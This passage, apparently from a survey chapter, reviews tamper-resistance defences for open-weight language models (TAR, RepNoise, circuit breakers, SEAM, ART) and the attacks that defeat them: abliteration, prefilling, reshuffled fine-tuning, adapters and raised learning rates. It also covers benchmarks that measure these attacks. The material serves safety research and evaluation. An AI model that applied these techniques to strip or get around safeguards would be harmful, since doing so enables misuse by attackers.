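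Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for offensive hacking, but it left up others with similar descriptions and did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked about the difference in treatment. Because the rules depend on what a model is designed for, the removal of a model's refusals does not by itself determine whether it breaks them.

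Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, regards them as censorship and says that removal merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Researchers who test computer security have legitimate uses for a model that doesn't refuse. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves but sees a difference between that and distributing such models to everyone. Taking down the most popular of these models would probably stop some casual users, but it would do little to stop a group that can spend $1,200.

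### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

Removing a refusal gives an attacker access to what the model can already do, without adding knowledge or skill that the model lacks. The tests in this section often don't separate a model's willingness to help from its ability to help, because most of them record whether the model complied, and a judge can mark an answer as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

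Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known bugs in a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a harder set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none. If GLM-5.2 failed because it lacked the skill, removing its refusals would not have enabled it to do those tasks, and an attacker would have had to teach it the skill or wait for GLM-5.3.

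Teaching a model a skill takes more than a hundred examples of compliance. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security before releasing it. OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and trained it as a coding agent on hacking exercises. This was reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments, which takes far more expertise and computing than the early fine-tuning attacks.

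Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" for biological risk. So in August 2025, gpt-oss's limited ability restrained misuse more than its refusals could. This result applies only to the training OpenAI tried, not to methods developed since.

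## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

Refusal training determines how a model behaves at release, but not how it changes when someone trains it further. Since 2022, researchers have looked for weights that serve ordinary users about as well as before but give an attacker little benefit from harmful fine-tuning.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set the goal that later methods share. Adapting the released model to a harmful task should cost so much that an attacker would rather start from scratch, with a network of the same shape and random weights. They measured how far a model falls short of that goal by

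E(w) = max M(f(w, D)) − max M(f(w_random, D))

D is the attacker's dataset, f is a way of fine-tuning, and M is how well the resulting model does the harmful task. Each maximum is over all the ways of fine-tuning that the attacker has the resources to try. For an ordinary pretrained model, E is large, because pretraining gives the attacker a head start. For an ideal self-destructing model, E is zero or less. No developer needs to do better, since anyone can start from random weights. For a large language model, starting from random weights means paying for most of the original training again.

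Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognize a person's profession but to be no help in learning to identify the person's gender. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" because otherwise even a randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

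Meta-learned adversarial censoring simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, then changes the original weights to make that attacker do worse. With 16 simulated steps, the protected model was about as poor a starting point as a network with random weights, even for attackers who fine-tuned for up to 1,000 steps and tried 50 combinations of settings. A simpler method, which removed information about gender from the activations without simulating any fine-tuning, didn't hinder the attacker at all.

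The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. Henderson and colleagues also warned against overconfidence, since attackers would learn to overcome some of these techniques. They pointed out that restricting access to one model achieves little when an equally capable model is freely available. The same is true of self-destructing models, because an attacker who finds one hard to fine-tune can download a different model.

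### How TAR simulates an attack

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, applies the same idea to a modern chat model. Mazeika, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues wanted Llama 3 8B to lack expert knowledge useful for biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, even after somebody had fine-tuned it on such material. They began by pushing the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values. That alone lowered its biosecurity score almost to the level of guessing, but fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back. TAR then repeats four steps:

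1. Make a copy of the current weights and fine-tune it on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how much hazardous ability the copy has.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would lower that measure, and apply the change to the original weights instead of the copy.
4. In the same update, add a retain loss, which penalizes damage to ordinary abilities. Then discard the copy and simulate another attack.

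In symbols, TAR looks for

min over w of λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(w))] + λ_retain · L_retain(w)

E is the average over the simulated attacks, L_TR measures the attacked copy's hazardous ability, and the two λs set how much weight each goal gets. The retain loss is

L_retain(w) = L(w) + ‖h(w) − h(w₀)‖²

calculated on ordinary text. L is the usual next-token loss, h stands for the activations, and w₀ is the model as it was before the simulated attacks began. The second term keeps the model's internal processing of ordinary text close to what it was.

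The calculation in step 3 is hard to do exactly because each original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(w) = w + Δ, so it can use the gradient at the attacked weights in place of the gradient at the original ones. Even with this shortcut, training a fairly small model on 750 rounds of simulated attacks took eight data-centre graphics processors.

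A natural choice for L_TR would be the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, which is what Henderson and colleagues used. When Mazeika and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss shoot up for the first few steps, after which it quickly came down again. They got better results by rewarding high entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is highest when the model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which makes its predictions no better than random guessing. Training for high entropy eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the simulated fine-tuning. A version of TAR that protects refusals uses a different tamper-resistance loss (L_TR), based on whether the attacked copy still favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

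### TAR's results and what they cost

Mazeika and colleagues scored their models on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself. Random guessing scores 25%. The team trained a separate model for each field and attacked it with 24 or 26 kinds of fine-tuning, usually for 500 steps. The scores after attacks are averages.

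| Accuracy | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Best of four other methods, after attacks | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

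The other methods lowered hazardous-knowledge scores before an attack but lost most of that protection afterwards, while TAR kept most of it. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average. With less weight on tamper resistance, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge instead of 54.7%, but attacks raised its hazardous-knowledge score to 39.9%.

A model with TAR can still learn harmless subjects. Training the biosecurity version on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its score on hazardous knowledge by only two points. But when TAR withstands harmful fine-tuning, the model tends to lose its general knowledge as well. Mazeika and colleagues note that this could affect honest users whose training data includes some of the blocked material. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes on microbiology texts might end up with a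 much worse model and not know why.

The version that protects refusals was less effective. Across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Small changes that defeat TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the attacks on TAR and another method, RepNoise. They used only fine-tuning, which both methods are designed to resist, and made small changes that an attacker might make without thinking about the defence.

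Changing the random order of the training examples can make attacks on TAR much more successful. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. It reported that two of its biosecurity attacks failed completely and a third recovered a score of about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated these three attacks five times each, using the same code but a different random order each time. The best attempt with each attack scored above 60%, not far below the original model.

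Mazeika and colleagues then found that a fault in a widely used software library had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one. As a result, their test attacks presented the examples in orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected this, the protection held consistently for about 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000. The scores in the table come from the corrected version.

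Variation between fine-tuning runs favours the attacker, who can test each result privately and keep the best. If one run in five succeeds and the runs are independent, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success.

Attacks also succeeded more reliably with Hugging Face's standard training program than with the one TAR's designers had written, and slight changes to the settings helped too. Qi and colleagues traced this to the start of the attack, when TAR makes the gradients so large that the first updates seem to wreck the model. With settings that avoided this instability, the loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the model's score every time. TAR may therefore depend heavily on early instability that a careful attacker can avoid.

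Low-rank adapters also got past TAR, as its designers had reported. But only 2 of the 28 attacks in their original test used adapters, so the success of those attacks barely affected the average. If 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two bring it up to 65%, the average is 30.6%, which looks like a successful defence. But an attacker would use one of the two that work and get 65%.

Even without any further training, an early version of TAR retained more biosecurity knowledge than its score suggested. It scored about 25% when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues laid the questions out as a chat and read the full answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that hazardous material had got into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and retrained the model without it. The new version no longer had this weakness, but Qi and colleagues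 found it overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. It also complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama 3 would have refused, which a test of biosecurity knowledge would not reveal.

Qi and colleagues' most revealing change was to fine-tune the model only on text covering knowledge that TAR was designed to preserve. The model recovered most of its biosecurity score. Since that text didn't contain the hazardous knowledge, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

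### RepNoise and circuit breakers

TAR measures what happens after a simulated attack. RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, developed, simulates no attack and tries instead to leave fine-tuning with nothing to build on. It minimizes

L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the usual loss on harmless text, and minimizing it keeps the model useful. L_harmful has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less probable. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. If the activations looked exactly like noise, they would carry no information about the text, and later layers couldn't use them to write a harmful answer.

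Rosati and colleagues found that only making harmful answers improbable left the harmful information in the model's activations, and stronger attacks restored the harmful behaviour. They therefore applied the noise term at every layer.

In a test of RepNoise, the smallest Llama 2 chat model was fine-tuned on up to 10,000 harmful answers, and a classifier scored the results from 0 (harmless) to 1. The unprotected model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack's strength, while the score with RepNoise never exceeded 0.13. Giving the model more refusal training before the attack made no difference, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76.

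The code for these RepNoise tests always presented the examples in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful result was almost as bad as the unprotected model's. The attacks consistently defeated RepNoise when run with the standard training program.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. RepNoise seems to have disrupted the model's access to its knowledge in a way that almost any further training could repair. A hospital could therefore undo the safeguard by training the model on its own letters.

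Circuit breakers also change the activations on harmful text, but their designers were mainly trying to stop jailbreaks. The method trains the model until its activations on a harmful request are at right angles to the original model's:

cos(h(w), h(w₀)) = 0

After training with circuit breakers, the activations that used to lead to a harmful answer no longer occur. This has little effect on ordinary use. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored 8.0 for conversation with circuit breakers and 8.1 without them. But after fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% on the same model with ordinary refusal training. RepNoise did no better than refusal training either, at 74.5%, although that figure comes from the older Llama 2. The adaptive jailbreaks of Nasr and colleagues had already beaten circuit breakers without changing the weights.

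### SEAM and the cost of a successful attack

TAR and RepNoise try to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets the attacker make progress but tries to make that progress ruin the model. It compares two gradients: g_harm, which the attacker follows to make harmful answers more likely, and g_useful, which would improve the model's answers to ordinary questions. SEAM trains them to point in opposite directions by minimizing

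L_SEAM = −log(L_harm) + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_harm, g_useful)

The last term is the self-destructive loss. To see how it works, suppose an attacker takes one step, w ← w − η · g_harm. The loss on ordinary questions then changes by about

−η · ‖g_harm‖ · ‖g_useful‖ · cos(g_harm, g_useful)

A positive cosine makes this change negative, so the model gets better at ordinary questions too, but it gets worse at them if the cosine is negative. If both gradients have length 2, the cosine is −0.5 and η is 0.01, one step adds about 0.02 to the loss, which is hardly noticeable, but the damage builds up over hundreds of steps.

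An attack of only a few steps might therefore succeed before it damages the model much. The first term in L_SEAM raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps to bring it down. The logarithm keeps this term from overwhelming the others. The middle term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that this also preserved the model's ordinary abilities better than training on harmless text did.

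Minimizing the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as each weight changes. A model with 7 billion weights has about 49 quintillion second derivatives. SEAM estimates their effect by shifting the weights slightly, recalculating the gradients and comparing them with the old ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the main error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to the size of the shift, although rounding errors become a problem if the shift is too small.

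In their tests, weak fine-tuning attacks left the model largely harmless, and strong ones made it practically useless. They call this a no-win situation for the attacker, but only the attacked copy is ruined. The attacker still has the original download and can try again with other settings, though each attempt takes more computing time.

The self-destructive loss also compares the gradients only at or very near the released weights. It doesn't force the gradients to stay opposed after an attack has moved the model some distance, or when the attacker's data differs from the developer's, so experiments are needed to check whether they do.

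### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

An attacker can also avoid following g_harm. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two methods already known to work against ordinary refusal training. One removes the refusal direction from the weights (abliteration), and the other supplies the first words of the answer. Neither method trains the model or calculates a gradient.

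Researchers applied SEAM and TAR to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models on three collections of harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered harmfully, before and after abliteration.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
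| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often before the attack but gave it little protection afterwards. The model didn't self-destruct either, as its general knowledge score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5% when a single version of the edit was applied to every question. Supplying the first words of the answer was much less effective by itself. It raised the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails from 2% to 6% for SEAM and from 5% to 9% for TAR, though it worked better on smaller models.

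The table shows the best case for the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them produced a harmful answer. With one version chosen in advance, the share of BeaverTails requests answered was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR, barely above the 5% without an attack.

The results for TAR call for caution for other reasons too. The paper gives TAR's rate on HarmBench after the full search as 33% in one place and 77% in another. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own version of TAR, with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. That version scored 47.4% for general knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the original model, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from being worse at answering questions of any kind.

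Kuo and colleagues argue that SEAM and TAR assume an attacker must use fine-tuning to teach the model something harmful, when the model has usually learned it already in pretraining. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests with the same two attacks and concludes that current defences still achieve only shallow alignment.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with different models. It tests Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. One kind of attack gave the model a malicious system prompt and the first words of an answer. The other edited the model's activations to suppress refusals. Both substantially increased harmful answers. The paper recommends that developers test attacks through prompts, activations and weights before releasing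 a model, since an attacker will probably try the easiest method first.

### A partial remedy for abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also tried to defend against the edit with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which works like TAR but simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning. In each round, ART removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, computes a change that would make the edited copy worse at giving harmful answers, and applies that change to the original weights. Developers can use ART alone or add it to another safeguard.

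On Gemma 3 1B, ART alone reduced the success rate of abliteration on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced it from 76% to 55%. The model with ART alone refused 11% of harmless requests, while the original model refused none.

A test on Llama 3.1 8B compared its effects on both kinds of attack:

| Safeguard | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after abliteration |
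|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

TAR did far worse against abliteration here than in the earlier test, where the rate on the same set of requests was 26%. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers trained and attacked each model, so comparisons within one table are safer than comparisons between tables. In this table, the combination of TAR and ART did best overall, but it still failed on two-thirds of requests after a very cheap edit.

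### Why simulated attacks don't cover the others

ART alone made abliteration less effective and did nothing against fine-tuning. Its training had simulated only abliteration. The objective for TAR has the same limitation. It minimizes the average harm over the attacks that the developer simulates:

min over w of E[harm(attack(w))], for attacks in the simulated set

An attacker-operator chooses whichever attack works best, so a developer who wants to stop all of them needs

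min over w of max[harm(attack(w))], for all attacks the attacker can afford

A low value for the first expression is evidence of a low value for the second only if the simulated attacks resemble the real ones closely enough. Adversarial training against altered images has a similar problem, but the developer can limit the search to changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker who has the weights can change any of them by any amount, as long as the model still works afterwards.

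TAR and SEAM start from an ordinary model and change its weights, so a set of weights with the old abilities and no safeguard certainly exists. The training makes some ways of returning to such weights slow or damaging to the model. SEAM damages the model when fine-tuning moves its weights along g_harm, but abliteration changes the weights in a different way.

Resistance extends somewhat beyond the simulated attacks. TAR simulated 64 steps and resisted for about 500, and longer simulations gave longer protection. Developers can also add new attacks to the simulations as they discover them. During TAR's development, a two-stage training attack brought the biosecurity score back up to 58.7%. After Mazeika and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the simulations, it raised the score to only 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. But each addition takes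 more computing and has to be made before the model is released.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for TAR might cover about 500 steps of fine-tuning on all the weights, with settings like those its designers tried, but it would have to exclude fine-tuning with low-rank adapters.

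## Comparing defences under the same set of attacks

A safe rating like TL-15 is useful because every safe goes through the same test. For years, research on tamper resistance had no common test, so the designers of each defence chose which attacks to run, how long to run them and how to score the results. In 2026, several groups began running the same attacks on many defended models.

### Why published results were hard to compare

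*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared the original tests of four defences. Across three measures of harmfulness and three of ordinary ability, no two defences had a measure in common. For example, TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, was tested on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Vaccine, which disturbs a model's activations while training it to refuse, was tested on SST2, which asks whether film reviews are positive. These results don't show which of the two defences does more damage to a model.

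The attacks differed too. The RepNoise paper tested whether a fine-tuned model would give harmful answers, while the TAR paper mostly tested whether it could answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### How TamperBench attacks a model

TamperBench is a free set of programs for attacking a model's weights and activations and measuring the result. Hossain and colleagues applied it to 21 open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had defended, including one with TAR and one with circuit breakers.

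The comparison used nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless book text, as an honest operator might. One of these changes all the weights, and the other trains a low-rank adapter. Two more do the same with harmful answers, and a fifth uses harmful answers in French, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusals in all of them. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a jailbreak. The last leaves the weights unchanged and alters the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model.

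The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automated judge. For each answer, the score is

H = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and s and c are the judge's marks, from 1 to 5, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. After the malicious attacks, the chat version of Llama 3 8B refused 10% of requests and averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness, which gives a score of about 0.85.

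For almost every pairing of a model with an attack, an automated search made 40 attempts with different settings, such as the size and number of the steps. The attack on the prompt's internal values was too expensive for this, so it ran with one group of settings. Hossain and colleagues then took the most harmful result among the attempts that had cost the model no more than 10% of its general ability. A model's worst case is therefore

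max over attacks and settings of H, provided that A ≥ 0.9 × A₀

where A₀ is the model's ability before the attack and A its ability afterwards. This is close to what an attacker would do. Unlike the average in TAR's original tests, it also can't hide a single successful attack.

### Why the limit on lost ability matters

The search is designed to raise the harmfulness score, and it can do so in ways that badly damage the model's abilities. Without a limit on this damage, the attacked Qwen3-8B model with the highest harmfulness score got 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 59% before the attack. Each question has ten possible answers, so 18% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Such a model complies readily and may sound convincing, but it would give an attacker few instructions that work.

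The limit is also needed to judge self-destructing defences like SEAM fairly. If every harmful attempt ruins the model, no attempt stays within the limit and the defence scores well. A benchmark without the limit would count the same outcome as a success for the attacker.

The 10% limit is a matter of judgement. Allowing a 20% loss made the models look more vulnerable, especially two of the smaller Qwen3 models. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of the abilities an attacker might want. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests did too in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores were unrelated to changes on LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research. The limit could therefore rule out an attack that damages general knowledge but leaves those skills intact.

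### Results for the 21 models

In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 billion or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful answers was nearly as effective, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with an adapter, so an attacker doesn't need the more elaborate method.

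Small models seemed harder to attack, probably because they were less capable and not because they had better safeguards. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-weight one 0.84, but they refused at almost the same rate, 12% and 10%. The small model scored lower mostly because its answers were marked as vaguer and less convincing.

Refusal training also had no consistent effect on how harmful a model was after an attack. The finished Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful than their base versions, while the finished Llama 3 models were more harmful than theirs. The extra training seems to have taught the Llama models to write better answers of every kind, including harmful ones.

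Hossain and colleagues also ran a few tests on two larger models. After fine-tuning with an adapter, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. Size gave no protection in these few tests. Both larger models are still much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, though, and neither was tested with a defence.

Among the five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, TAR did best, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, the model with TAR still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. In 22% of its answers, it didn't give a letter as the question asked. When Hossain and colleagues had another model mark its full answers instead, its score rose to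 0.24, so missing letters don't explain most of the loss.

The 10% limit doesn't account for this loss because it is measured against each model's own score before the attack. Attackers who keep 90% of the TAR model's ability still have a very weak model. Some might give up and download a different one, as Henderson and colleagues foresaw in 2022, but honest users would have the same reason to switch.

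How much TAR appears to help also depends on the judge. The main results use GPT-4o mini to mark the answers. When a small model trained for this task marked them instead, TAR's average score after malicious attacks was 0.41, and the undefended model's was 0.76. TAR did better than the undefended model under both judges, but two papers that used the same requests and different judges could give very different impressions of how much it helps.

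*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) changed its conclusions about another defence, Triplet, between versions. Triplet trains a model to give harmful requests similar activations, so that the model can't work out a detailed answer to any one of them. The abstract of the first version, published in February, called Triplet "a leading alignment-stage defense". The later version drops that claim and reports that Triplet lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the average after malicious attacks unchanged at 0.85. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters might therefore benefit slightly from Triplet, but the defence would hardly hinder an attacker.

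### Defences tuned for a weak attack

Other researchers had trained those five models in different ways. Hossain and colleagues also trained each of seven defences themselves on the same three models, using the settings its designers recommended. Four of the seven left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two finished chat models. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

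Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the models still had harmfulness scores of 0.70 or more after attacks. The test may be unfair to CTRL, which rewrites training data to make it safer. Training on the same data without the rewriting did as much damage, so the data or the settings probably caused it. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from another defence, RSN-Tune, even when they used its designers' code.

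Some of the designers had only meant to resist weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues made one. It lasted at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. They then searched for the settings of two defences that worked best against it. One was a version of TAR, and the other was Booster, which looks one step ahead during training and adds this penalty to the loss:

λ · [L_harm(w) − L_harm(w − α · g)]

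L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, and g is its gradient, scaled to length 1. An attacker's first step moves the weights against the gradient to w − α · g, where α is the step length. The difference in brackets is the progress the attacker would make, and λ sets how strongly the training discourages it.

With its new settings, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It had a much smaller effect on the base version of Llama 3 8B, lowering the score from 0.56 to 0.41. TAR lowered the score of the chat version from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of model, defence and settings scored at least 0.82.

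Booster's penalty covers a single step from the released weights, and a long attack soon moves the weights further than that. This may be why Booster nearly stopped one attack on Qwen3-8B but did almost nothing against the other.

The result against the weak attack still has some practical value. Qi and colleagues distinguish the risk that an average user removes a safeguard by accident from the risk that a determined adversary removes it on purpose. A hospital whose training data contains a few harmful examples by mistake faces the first risk, and its situation is much closer to the weak attack. An attacker-operator chooses how long to train and how much of the data is harmful, so has no reason to stop at 64 steps or 2% harmful data.

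### Why counting steps misleads

Researchers usually report tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. The first version of the TAR paper claimed up to 5,000. Mazeika and colleagues now claim "hundreds of steps". Casper and colleagues reviewed independent tests of defences and also put the best result at several hundred steps. Designers often report that their own defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples.

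Each step normally uses a batch of examples, so the same training run contains fewer steps than examples. Ten thousand examples make 1,250 steps in batches of eight and about 156 in batches of 64. Some of the gap between what designers and independent testers report could therefore come from the choice of unit, but this can't explain the difference for TAR, whose original claim was already in steps.

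A bigger problem is that steps differ in size. The attacker chooses the learning rate, the η in the fine-tuning rule, which sets how far the weights move at each step. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested existing defences at several learning rates. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous biology and counted the steps until the model scored over 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, stopping after 510 steps if it hadn't. The table gives averages over three runs, with learning rates shown as multiples of the lowest one.

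| Safeguard | Lowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU (an unlearning method) | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, TAR withstood all 510 steps, and its score rose only from 29% to 31%. At ten times that rate, it lasted about 66 steps. A designer who tested only at the lowest rate could truthfully report that TAR resists 500 steps, even though an attacker could defeat it in about 66 by raising the rate.

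Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough idea of how far the weights could have moved. In units of the lowest rate, TAR failed at 630 when the rate was five times the lowest, 608 at eight times and 660 at ten times. The run at the lowest rate reached only 510, so TAR may have held out there partly because the run was too short, although the score had risen so little that the recovery would have had to be sudden. The calculation doesn't fit RepNoise, which failed at 200 units at five times the lowest rate but held out for 510 at the lowest.

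The model without a safeguard is the baseline for the other rows. It took 20 steps, which makes TAR's 66 less impressive. It also started with a score of 48%, so it had less to relearn, and part of TAR's lead comes from that difference. At the highest rate, the only model to outlast TAR was one whose developers had kept hazardous text out of its training data.

Rosati and colleagues made this comparison to support their own new method, so they had an interest in the older ones doing badly. But RepNoise, which also comes from Rosati, does as badly as the rest, and its designers had already acknowledged that high learning rates could overcome it. The test measures how fast a model relearns hazardous knowledge, whereas Hossain and colleagues measured how far it stops refusing, so TAR's results in the two studies concern different safeguards.

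Casper and colleagues list alternatives to training steps for measuring an attack, including tokens, computing and effort. They note that even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A step count therefore indicates little about an attacker's work without at least the learning rate, the batch size and a comparison with an undefended model.

### Watching the whole attack

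Most tests measure a model before the attack and again at the end. Suppose one model's safeguard lasts for 400 steps and another's for 50, and both models are equally harmful after 500. Tests at the start and finish would give them the same result. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore checked each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. They combined the checks into a tamper resistance integral, which in effect is the average over the run of

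safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP's biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong after t steps. Capability is its average score on three general tests. Multiplying the two at each point prevents a model from scoring high by being safe early in the run and capable later.

If both models in the example have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and safety drops from 0.7 to 0.4 when the safeguard fails, the product of capability and safety falls from 0.42 to 0.24. The model whose safeguard lasts 400 steps averages 0.38 over the run and the other averages 0.26, although both end at 0.24.

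Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, came first with a score of 0.358. TAR came last because its capability had collapsed. The paper gives its score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. TAR's average safety score of 0.917 is suspiciously high, since a model that guessed would get about a quarter of the questions right and score 0.75. The model with TAR also did worse than guessing on the general tests, averaging 0.144. It probably often failed to answer in the required format, as Hossain and colleagues also found, so its safety score partly reflects formatting errors.

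Small differences in the ranking mean little. Llama 3 8B defended by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations while training it to behave safely, scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Halving the batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, over four times the difference between the two models. Each test had only 100 questions. Every attack also used the same learning rate, which results from Rosati and colleagues suggest is a serious weakness.

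Safety did not fall steadily during the attacks and sometimes recovered for a while. A test that stopped during a recovery would make the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker can save copies of the model throughout the run and keep the least safe one, so a later recovery gives no protection. The lowest point on the safety curve is therefore more informative about a determined attacker than the average, which better measures how much a defence delays an attack.

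In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reported harmfulness and ability separately at 21 points in a much longer attack. They applied six defences to each of four models and fine-tuned every defended model on harmful answers for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. They used the smaller judge, which tends to give lower scores, so these figures aren't directly comparable with TamperBench's main results.

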